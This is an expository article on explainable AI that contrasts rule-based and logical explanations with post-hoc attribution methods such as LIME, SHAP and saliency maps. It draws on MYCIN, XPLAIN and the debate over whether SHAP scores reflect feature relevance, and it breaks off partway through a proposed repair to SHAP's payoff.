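# Combining symbolic and post-hoc explanations of AI systems

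## What the two kinds of explanation say about a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them, check them or are affected by them. The need for it grew as engineers moved from explicit rules to neural networks. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied explicit rules, so a medical program like MYCIN could display the rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to display, because it computes its outputs using millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to fit a set of examples. Someone who read the weights would learn almost nothing about why the network labelled one photograph a wolf and another a husky.

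Researchers have developed two kinds of explanation. A symbolic explanation consists of discrete, readable statements, such as a rule, a proof step or a logical condition. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a model after training. The most common post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a symptom, a word, a pixel) a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, these numbers form a heat map over the pixels or regions, called a saliency map. An explanation can be both symbolic and post-hoc, because the first term describes its form and the second its origin. A rule that a procedure derives from a trained network is one example. Most debate in the field, though, contrasts rules and logical conditions with attributions.

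These explanations answer different questions, and their answers can differ even for a toy program. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, illustrates one symbolic format with a scoring procedure that adds two points for a fever and one for a cough, and returns a positive result at two points or more. For a patient with both symptoms, the rule trace, or record of the steps, shows two points for the fever, one for the cough, a total of three, and a positive result. But the fever alone guarantees that result, since the patient would test positive with or without the cough. Without the fever, the result would be negative. A measure of how much each symptom counted would give the fever all the credit and the cough none. The trace is therefore a true record of the program, but it includes a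 step, adding a point for the cough, that made no difference to the result.

A saliency map shows which region of an image influenced a model's decision, but not what the model responded to there. If the map highlights a bird's wing, the network may have responded to the shape, the colour or the edge against the sky, and the viewer has to infer which. Leaving this work to the user was the main complaint of Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*. They distinguished interpretable systems, whose mathematics a user can follow, from comprehensible systems, which emit words or pictures along with the output. In their view, both leave users to put the explanation together, and users with different background knowledge will put together different ones. They also found rules insufficient, because a rule shows how a decision came about but not why. They wanted a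 reasoning engine that connects a model's symbols through a knowledge base and produces the line of reasoning itself. Theirs is a position paper and does not test the proposal experimentally.

### How the attribution methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which treats the model as a black box that can only be queried. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes thousands of variants by deleting random parts (in an image, it greys out patches), runs the model on each variant and records the output. Each variant gets a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted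 records, using a limited number of parts, and the coefficients are the explanation. This linear model is called a surrogate model because it approximates the complex one, but only near this one input.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 12 named snow as a possible cue after seeing the predictions alone, and 25 did after seeing the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of image patches can express that, and if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure introduces its own uncertainty, which the coefficients alone do not show.

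SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the features play the part of the members. The payoff v(S) of a set of features S is the model's expected output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. With F as the set of all features, the SHAP score of feature i is

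φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: fix the features one after another, in every possible order, note how far the expected output moves when feature i has its turn, and take the average. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution has that property together with two more: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof presupposes the payoff, however, and whether the expected output is the right payoff is something that logicians dispute. An exact calculation needs all 2^|F| sets. Kernel SHAP, their approximation, therefore samples sets and fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, except that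 theory dictates the weights: for a set of k out of M features, (M − 1) / [C(M,k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M,k) is the number of such sets. Nearly empty and nearly complete sets weigh most.

Gradient saliency needs access to the network's internals. If S(x) is the score of a class for the image x, the map is the derivative ∂S/∂x, which has one number per pixel and measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Its weakness is that the derivative describes only tiny changes, so a feature can be decisive but have a gradient near zero where the score has levelled off. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several of the many repairs: multiplying the gradient by the input, summing gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the image (integrated gradients),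 and averaging the maps of noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad). Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, which produces crisp pictures.

Grad-CAM, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid and averages it over the positions to get one weight per grid. It then computes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a blurry heatmap of the regions that support the class. Multiplying this heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has pixel-level detail.

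Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. In the basic rule, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes to each neuron j below it the share aⱼwⱼₖ / Σ aⱼwⱼₖ of that relevance, where aⱼ is the activity of j, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection, and the sum is over all neurons that feed k. Apart from biases and rounding terms, the total relevance stays constant across layers, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. Practitioners vary the rule with depth because, as Adebayo and colleagues report from earlier work, one standard version of the method gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input when applied to a common type of network without bias terms. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses the basic rule in a network's upper layers and a variant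 that favours positive contributions in its convolutional layers.

### Explanations with a guarantee

None of these methods promises anything about inputs other than the one at hand. Logic-based explanations do. The definitions below follow Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk by one of SHAP's sharpest critics, though the definitions themselves do not depend on that quarrel. Let κ be a classifier, v = (v₁, …, vₘ) an input and c = κ(v) the predicted class. A set A of features is sufficient for the prediction when

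for every input x: if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in A, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no redundant member, so that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. It answers "why this class?" and reads as a rule: IF the features in A have these values, THEN the class is c. The set is smallest only in that sense, and a prediction may have several abductive explanations of different sizes. The counterpart answers "why not another class?" A set C of features can change the prediction when

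there is an input x with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside C, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is such a set, again with no redundant member. Each abductive explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and removing any of its features would break this property. The reverse also holds, so any feature that appears in one kind of explanation appears in the other. Marques-Silva calls these features relevant and all others irrelevant. In his example, the model computes the OR of four yes/no features, and the input is (0,0,0,1). Feature 4 is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, so the other three features are irrelevant to this prediction.

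Proving that an explanation holds for every input can take a lot of computation. Sampling cannot prove it, so an automated reasoner has to search a logical encoding of the whole model for a counterexample. According to Marques-Silva, this takes polynomial time for decision trees, is hard in theory but quick in practice for random forests, and has begun to scale for neural networks only in recent years. Checking the explanation only against a sample of inputs takes less computation and works for any model, but the guarantee then covers only that sample. Because the full guarantee also covers combinations of values that never occur in reality, an explanation may need extra features just to rule those out.

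### One decision explained both ways

Suppose two buildings each have an alarm with two sensors, x1 and x2. Each sensor reads either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. One alarm is wired as "x1 AND x2" and the other as "x1 OR x2". In both buildings, both sensors read 1 and the alarm sounds.

For the AND alarm, the expected output with nothing fixed is 1/4, because one combination in four sets it off. Fixing one sensor at 1 raises the expected output to 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. A sensor adds 1/4 if it is fixed first and 1/2 if it is fixed second, an average of 3/8. For the OR alarm, the expected output starts at 3/4 and reaches 1 once either sensor is fixed at 1. A sensor adds 1/4 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, an average of 1/8.

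| Input (1,1) | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing fixed | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| SHAP scores of x1 and x2 | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| Scores rescaled to a total of 100% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Abductive explanations | {1,2} | {1} and {2} |
| Contrastive explanations | {1} and {2} | {1,2} |

Software that rescales scores for display, as heat map software usually does, would draw the same picture for both alarms. The difference between the rules matters to a technician, because one dead sensor silences the AND alarm but not the OR alarm.

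With two features, the rescaling is what hides the difference between the alarms, since the raw scores and the starting value of 1/4 or 3/4 are enough to tell them apart. With three sensors, the raw scores and starting values can also match. Suppose one alarm sounds when at least two of three sensors read 1, another sounds when an odd number of them do, and all three read 1. Both alarms have an expected output of 1/2 with nothing fixed, and in both each sensor scores 1/6. Yet any two sensors guarantee the first result, while the second needs all three. The scores are correct, but averaging over orderings discards information about which features can stand in for which. A rule keeps that information but contains no amounts, so {1,2} doesn't show whether one of the two features accounts for most of the effect on the output across the other inputs.

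### Faithfulness, and one way to test it

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing. An abductive explanation is faithful by construction if the reasoner worked on an exact encoding of the model. A saliency map has no such guarantee, so its faithfulness has to be shown. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the map should ideally pick out all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

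The faithfulness of an attribution map is hard to measure. The usual test alters the regions that the map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls, but the result depends on the size of the altered patches and on what replaces them. A network that wasn't trained on partly blank photographs may also be reacting to the blank areas themselves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, such as masking words. The attribution scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included them.

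In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues altered the model instead of the image. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if a saliency map explains the network, destroying the weights should destroy the map. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the map and compared it with the original, using the rank order of the pixels and other similarity measures. In a companion test, they retrained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of properly trained networks.

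The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network was randomized, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible through several stages of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once. A viewer who went by the outline would have mistaken the map of a randomized network for a real explanation.

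Later work considerably weakened the case for this check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation check with a test that blurs image regions and measures how the prediction changes. The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite order. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation check but clearly beat the gradient methods on the blurring test. Some of these researchers had helped to invent relevance propagation and so had a stake in the result, but their two explanations for the reversal can be checked on paper.

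One concerns the yardstick. The structural similarity index, a common measure of likeness between images, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise the covariance is zero and the factor all but vanishes. Pure noise therefore earns a nearly perfect score on a test where low similarity is good, and gradient maps of deep networks are notoriously noisy.

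The other explanation is that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower layers φ intact, so the network still has the form g(φ(x)). If φ ignores a patch of lake, no g on top of it can respond to the lake, and a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some likeness between the two maps is then a merit. This argument does not defend Guided Backpropagation in the case where Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, and they cite a separate theoretical result that the method partly reconstructs its input. Still, the check is not a sound way to rank methods, because a method can pass it easily and can fail it for reasons other than being unfaithful.

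Researchers still use the randomisation check, but alongside other measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that asks for the result of at least one of the two randomisation tests, together with a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the check on its own new attribution methods as a complementary diagnostic and cites the check's known shortcomings. One of these methods gives almost the same attributions when the last three layers are randomised, with similarity close to 1, which might have been enough to discard the method before 2022.

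### Three ways for symbols to enter

When the model is a neural network, symbols can be introduced at different stages. Stan and colleagues sort 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, by that stage.

In 79 of them, a procedure extracts a rule set, a decision tree or a small program that imitates the network's behaviour after training, leaving the network unchanged. The result is both symbolic and post-hoc, and has the risks of both. A rule set that covers all the unusual cases becomes too long to read, so a short one leaves some out. Because the extracted explanation only approximates the network, its readability is not evidence that it is faithful.

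Another 71 studies inject symbols during training, usually by adding a penalty for breaking rules. The network minimises L(θ) + λL_sym(θ; C), where θ stands for the weights, L(θ) for the prediction error, C for the set of rules, L_sym for the degree to which the network breaks them, and λ for the strength of the penalty. A rule might state that every pregnant patient with diabetes counts as high-risk. The penalty makes violations rarer, but only constraints in the architecture itself can guarantee that there are none. With a penalty alone, nobody can cite the rule as the explanation of a particular output without checking that the network obeyed it.

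The largest group, 123 studies, builds neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network and an explicit symbolic reasoner both contribute to the output. The computation itself produces the explanation, as a proof, a path through a tree or a list of the rules that fired. Stan and colleagues report a marked shift towards such designs after 2020.

The counts show where researchers have put their effort, but they are weak evidence of what works. The review drew mainly on highly ranked journals and conferences, acknowledges that some studies sit on the border between groups, and found few experiments with human subjects. Building symbols into a system also does not remove the need for post-hoc methods. In a common design, a neural network identifies the objects in an image and a reasoner draws conclusions from them. The proof then starts from "there is a wheel", and explaining why the network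 detected a wheel takes a post-hoc method such as a saliency map.

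## MYCIN: what a rule trace explained and what it left out

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a severe infection and which antibiotics to give. A team at Stanford University built it in the 1970s using if-then rules obtained from specialists. It asked the doctor questions one at a time, and the doctor could either answer or type a question back. Explanation was part of the original design. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, argues that doctors are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain its actions.

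One of the shorter rules, Rule 009, reads roughly as follows:

IF the organism is gram-negative AND the organism is round, THEN it is Neisseria (0.8).

"Gram-negative" is one result of a standard staining test. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. MYCIN stored the rule as LISP code, built like all its rules from a library of 60 basic functions. Each function had an English template with blanks, which MYCIN filled in to give the doctor a translation of any rule it ran.

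MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tried them in turn. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, often with rules of its own. If there were no rules for a fact, such as the result of the staining test, the program asked the doctor. It stored all this in a tree that listed each goal, the rules tried for it, and why any rule had failed.

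In a sample consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037, which in shortened form is:

IF the organism is gram-negative AND rod-shaped AND able to grow with or without oxygen AND the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, THEN its category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).

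The display lists the first three conditions as already established, so the doctor can see that only the fourth is open. A second WHY moves one level up the tree and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor types HOW for the oxygen condition, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which had given a certainty factor of 0.8 to "with or without oxygen" and 0.2 to "only without". For the staining result, MYCIN displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

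The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When asked about streptococcus, MYCIN found the only rule that could have concluded it, Rule 033, and reported that the rule requires a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. This is weaker than a contrastive explanation in the logical sense, because MYCIN never tried the rule once it found that one condition was false, so the record doesn't show that a round organism would have changed the result.

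Scott and colleagues wrote part of these explanations by hand, using what they knew about MYCIN's rule interpreter, the component that determines which rule to try next. They did not try to have MYCIN read the interpreter's code. If an engineer had changed the interpreter without updating the explanation routines, the explanations could have described the old version.

### The reasons missing from the rules

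In MYCIN, WHY could only mean "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" Such explanations proved surprisingly unhelpful to students when William Clancey, a member of the team, built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article on the problem, Clancey traces the failure to the rules themselves.

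His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. In 1975, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and turns the permanent teeth black, which people don't want. The rule contains none of these steps. A trace could accurately show that the patient was six and that the rule therefore excluded the drug. But a doctor whose young patient may die of the infection needs the missing steps, because they show that the rule protects the child's teeth and should be broken in this case. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar gap in a rule that combines two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside, but doesn't mention that the drugs reinforce each other against serious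 Pseudomonas infections.

Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps in the reasoning stay much the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor skips them, and a program can perform well without them.

The rules also omitted the strategy behind the order of the questions. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain kinds of bacterial meningitis. Its fourth condition is that the patient is over 17, and its fifth is that the patient is an alcoholic. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but it keeps the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. The rule doesn't mark the age condition as a filter, so a student could easily mistake it for medical evidence.

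The order of the rules had even less justification. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why a question about alcoholism came before one about steroids, the only true answer was that rule 535 had been entered before rule 543.

Clancey wrote a demonstration program to supply the missing reasons behind MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its output for one conclusion of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

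Clancey considered writing these steps into the rules themselves but saw a difficulty. Doctors can't confirm many of the causal steps directly, and they often infer the organism's route from the diagnosis. Someone who tried to establish every step first would be an inefficient diagnostician. The justification therefore has to be kept separate from the diagnostic reasoning, which means it can be wrong even when the rule works. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biological research has discredited that account, but the sign is still useful and the phrase still helps people remember it. By 1993 Clancey regarded justifications as "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers interpret why someone wrote a rule but do not prove it correct.

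### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout tried to record the reasons behind a program's steps while it was being written, before they were lost. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to a person who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful and poisonous doses are close together.

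An earlier version of the program explained itself by translating its code into English, much as MYCIN did. Its explanation for calcium was that if the blood level was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia, or excess calcium, to a list of reasons. The explanation was accurate, but it mixed medicine with program bookkeeping and left out why calcium matters. Swartout rejected the alternative of attaching prewritten explanations because someone can change the code without updating the text.

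In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a value, which a translation of the code can answer. Others asked why a step was reasonable. When one of them asked about a temporary cut in the dose, the experimenter had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. A third group of questions concerned the program's wording, such as whether abnormal but steady kidney function counted as "stable". Swartout designed XPLAIN to handle the first two kinds of question.

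XPLAIN uses an automatic programmer to write the advisor. The programmer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and splits it into smaller goals until only basic operations remain. It needs a domain model, which contains facts about causes, and domain principles, which contain methods with blanks in them. One principle covers the risk of poisoning. Its pattern matches any finding that, combined with a raised level of the drug, causes something dangerous. Its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding and to maintain the dose otherwise.

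The pattern matches the digitalis model in two places, high calcium and low potassium. Each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the heart's natural pacemaker. Digitalis does too, and the combined effect can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. The automatic programmer fills in the method once for each match, producing two pieces of dosing code, and saves the matches. If the doctor types "why" when the program requests the potassium level, XPLAIN turns the saved match into sentences about the heart, the danger and the smaller dose. If the doctor does the same for calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter reply that points out the parallel with potassium.

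XPLAIN derives both the code and its justification from the same causal links. If someone deleted the link between calcium and the pacemaker and reran the automatic programmer, the calcium check and its explanation would both disappear. Prewritten text isn't tied to the code in this way. But the tie guarantees only that the justification matches how the program was derived. A false link in the model would produce bad advice and a fluent justification for it. The links also have no numerical weights, and the developer supplies any numbers the program needs. The causal account therefore supports reducing the dose but doesn't show that any particular reduction is right.

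This takes extra work, since someone has to write out the facts and the methods separately and in full. Some of that work can be reused in other programs. According to Swartout, most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a new domain model.

### Explanations built by a second process

XPLAIN still explained steps that the program took. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped the requirement that an explanation follow those steps. They argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed problem-solving steps, and so suited the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. Their approach, introduced in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), treats explaining a conclusion as a separate problem. A second process builds a new line of argument, which can leave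 out the dead ends or follow a route that the original program never took.

Mathematicians do something similar when they find a proof by trial and error and publish a tidy version. Leaving out the search does no harm, because readers can check the proof on its own. In a diagnosis, the hidden reasoning can matter a great deal. Suppose a program attributes meningitis to Pseudomonas because the patient has burns, while the explanation cites the patient's steroid treatment. Both facts are on file, and either would be a plausible medical reason. If the doctor then discovers that the patient never took the steroids, the explanation no longer holds, but the program's conclusion does not change.

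So symbolic systems acquired post-hoc explanations too, and these, like saliency maps, may not be faithful to the program they explain. They can be checked in much the same way as an attribution, by changing the fact that the explanation cites, rerunning the original program, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested how users respond to different kinds of explanation. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system that offered traces, justifications and accounts of strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to them, and justifications did the most to change their attitudes. This fits Clancey's view of what the rules lacked, although twenty people is a small sample. The result also concerns acceptance, which a convincing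 justification for a bad rule might raise just as much. Traces themselves can be made easier to use. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) found in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* that grouping details improved understanding and removing irrelevant ones reduced effort.

A trace still has one advantage over the alternatives: it records the computation itself. If MYCIN's trace lists Rule 037 as having succeeded, the program applied that rule, and a doctor who disagrees with the result knows which rule to dispute. But the trace doesn't show whether the rule is medically correct. Clancey describes cases of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by Coccidioides, a fungus that people normally encountered by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the fungus to these patients, who hadn't needed to travel there. A program with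 a rule that required travel would have dismissed the correct diagnosis, and its trace would have recorded that reasoning accurately. A doctor who knew that travel mattered because it exposed people to the fungus could work out that wind could expose them too.

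## Shapley scores and logical explanations that disagree about the same classifier

A rule trace and a medical justification can both be right about the same diagnosis because they explain different things about it. SHAP scores and abductive explanations are harder to reconcile because people use both to find out which features were responsible for a prediction. João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have argued since 2023 that SHAP scores can get this wrong. Their examples use exact scores for models small enough to check by hand, so approximation error doesn't account for the problem.

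They judge scores by whether they reflect feature relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. They expect a sound score to be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. In a slightly more general form, where a is any positive number, the model's output is

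- 1 if x1 = 1,
- 1 − 6a if x1 = 0 and x2 = 0,
- 1 + 2a if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

Létoffé and colleagues use a = 1/4, which makes the last two outputs −1/2 and 3/2. The input to explain is (1,1), where the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output whatever x2 is, but fixing x2 at 1 doesn't, because the output would be 1 + 2a if x1 were 0. So x1 on its own is the only abductive explanation, and x2 is irrelevant.

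The following table gives the expected outputs that SHAP uses when all four inputs are equally likely. Its last column is for a proposed repair discussed below.

| Features fixed | Expected output | 1 if the output is guaranteed, else 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 − a | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 + a | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders in which to fix them, and each counts for half:

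φ₁ = ½[1 − (1 − a)] + ½[1 − (1 + a)] = ½a − ½a = 0

φ₂ = ½[(1 + a) − (1 − a)] + ½[1 − 1] = a

The feature that determines the output, x1, has a Shapley score of zero, and the irrelevant feature receives all of the attribution. Fixing x1 raises the expected output by *a* if x1 is fixed first and lowers it by *a* if x1 is fixed second, so the two contributions cancel when averaged.

The exact cancellation depends on the numbers 6 and 2, but the wrong ranking also occurs with other numbers. Suppose the two outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − d and 1 + u, with d and u both positive. The same calculation gives x1 a score of (d − 3u)/8 and x2 a score of (d + u)/8, so the irrelevant feature, x2, has the larger absolute score whenever d is greater than u. The problem can also occur when the output has no sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model, with a limit on how fast its output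 can change, in which the decisive feature again scores zero and the other one does not.

### How often the two disagree

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, one for each way to assign a 0 or a 1 to the 16 possible inputs. For every function and input, they computed the exact SHAP scores and worked out which features were relevant. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) left out the two functions whose output never changes and added comparisons.

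| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in size | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score in size | 1.90% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they count a function if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. Counted by input, an irrelevant feature ranks highest in 1,664 of 1,048,544 cases, or about 0.16%. The 99.67% is also less alarming than it looks, because a feature that is irrelevant for one input usually affects the output for others. SHAP averages over those others too, so a score of exactly zero would be a coincidence.

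Most of these functions are also arbitrary patterns that no one would train a model to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore trained decision trees on six small datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and on over half the inputs in three of the datasets. For one input in the xd6 dataset, two of the three highest-ranked features were irrelevant. Wrong rankings were common, but no relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six trees, so this most extreme failure may be rare in practice.

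The experiments also found a separate problem with the SHAP software, which normally estimates the scores instead of computing them exactly. Its estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 3.53% of 3,200 inputs. A better estimator could fix that, but it would not change the exact scores that the two-feature example calls into question.

### Whether the disagreement shows an error

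One defence of SHAP concerns the sign of the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the values of x2, x3 and x4 guarantee an output of 0, so x1 is irrelevant. Yet x1 scores about 0.172, and each of the others scores about −0.120.

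A positive score means that x1 = 0 pushes the expected output towards 1, while the prediction is 0. On this reading, the SHAP score marks x1 as evidence against the prediction, and its size is not a mistake. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that x1 plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. The sign also cannot explain every case, because they find that 11.65% of the functions they examine have at least one input for which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one with the same sign.

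Even so, calling x1 unimportant in this example is too strong. Because x1 is 0, switching on any one of the other features would change the output to 1, whereas no change to them could do that if x1 were 1. Someone who wants to know how easily the decision could have changed therefore needs to know about x1, although it appears in no abductive or contrastive explanation. The contrastive explanations hold its value fixed.

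A broader defence is that SHAP and the logical definitions capture different things. SHAP measures how far the expected output moves as feature values become known. In the two-feature example, the expected output is 1 − a when neither value is known and 1 + a once x2 is known to be 1. The score of x2 correctly reflects this shift.

The scores do not break the rules that define Shapley values either. One of those rules gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the payoff. The rule does not apply to x2, which has no effect when x1 is 1 but a large effect when x1 is 0. The converse of the rule does not hold, because a feature can also score zero when its effects cancel out, as those of x1 do. In an earlier paper, which Huang and Marques-Silva quote, Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that the contributions would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. The zero for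 x1 is a counterexample.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) addresses the objection that the two measures cannot be compared. It considers adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction, but only those in which every alteration is needed. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a feature is altered in at least one such example exactly when it is relevant. This gives relevance a practical meaning, but it isn't independent evidence that relevance captures importance. Such a set of alterations is a contrastive explanation under another name, and the features in contrastive explanations are the relevant ones.

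A simpler test, which does not assume the logical definition, starts from (1,1) in the two-feature example and changes one feature at a time. Changing x2 leaves the output at 1, while changing x1 moves it to 1 + 2a. A user who relied on the scores to decide which feature to change would therefore pick the wrong one. The error comes from using the scores to answer a question about changing this output. Someone who used them to learn how the value of x2 shifts the expected output would get the right answer. The counterexamples therefore refute a common reading of SHAP scores as measures of what a particular output depended on, but they do not show that SHAP mismeasures the quantity it defines.

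Logical definitions separate relevant features from irrelevant ones but don't determine how to rank the relevant ones. Several scoring methods respect that division and still rank the relevant features differently, so a low match between SHAP and any one of them is weak evidence against SHAP. An irrelevant feature at the top of SHAP's ranking is much stronger evidence, at least for a user who wants to know what to change.

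Létoffé and colleagues quote one group of researchers who acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP but defend it by pointing to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and say that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP should be reassessed. Their examples justify checking studies that used the scores to say what an individual prediction depended on, but do not show how many published conclusions would change.

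### A payoff that counts only guarantees

The proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the payoff. A set of features is now worth 1 if fixing it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, as in the last column of the table for the two-feature example. The scores become

φ₁ = ½[1 − 0] + ½[1 − 0] = 1

φ₂ = ½[0 − 0] + ½[1 − 1] = 0.

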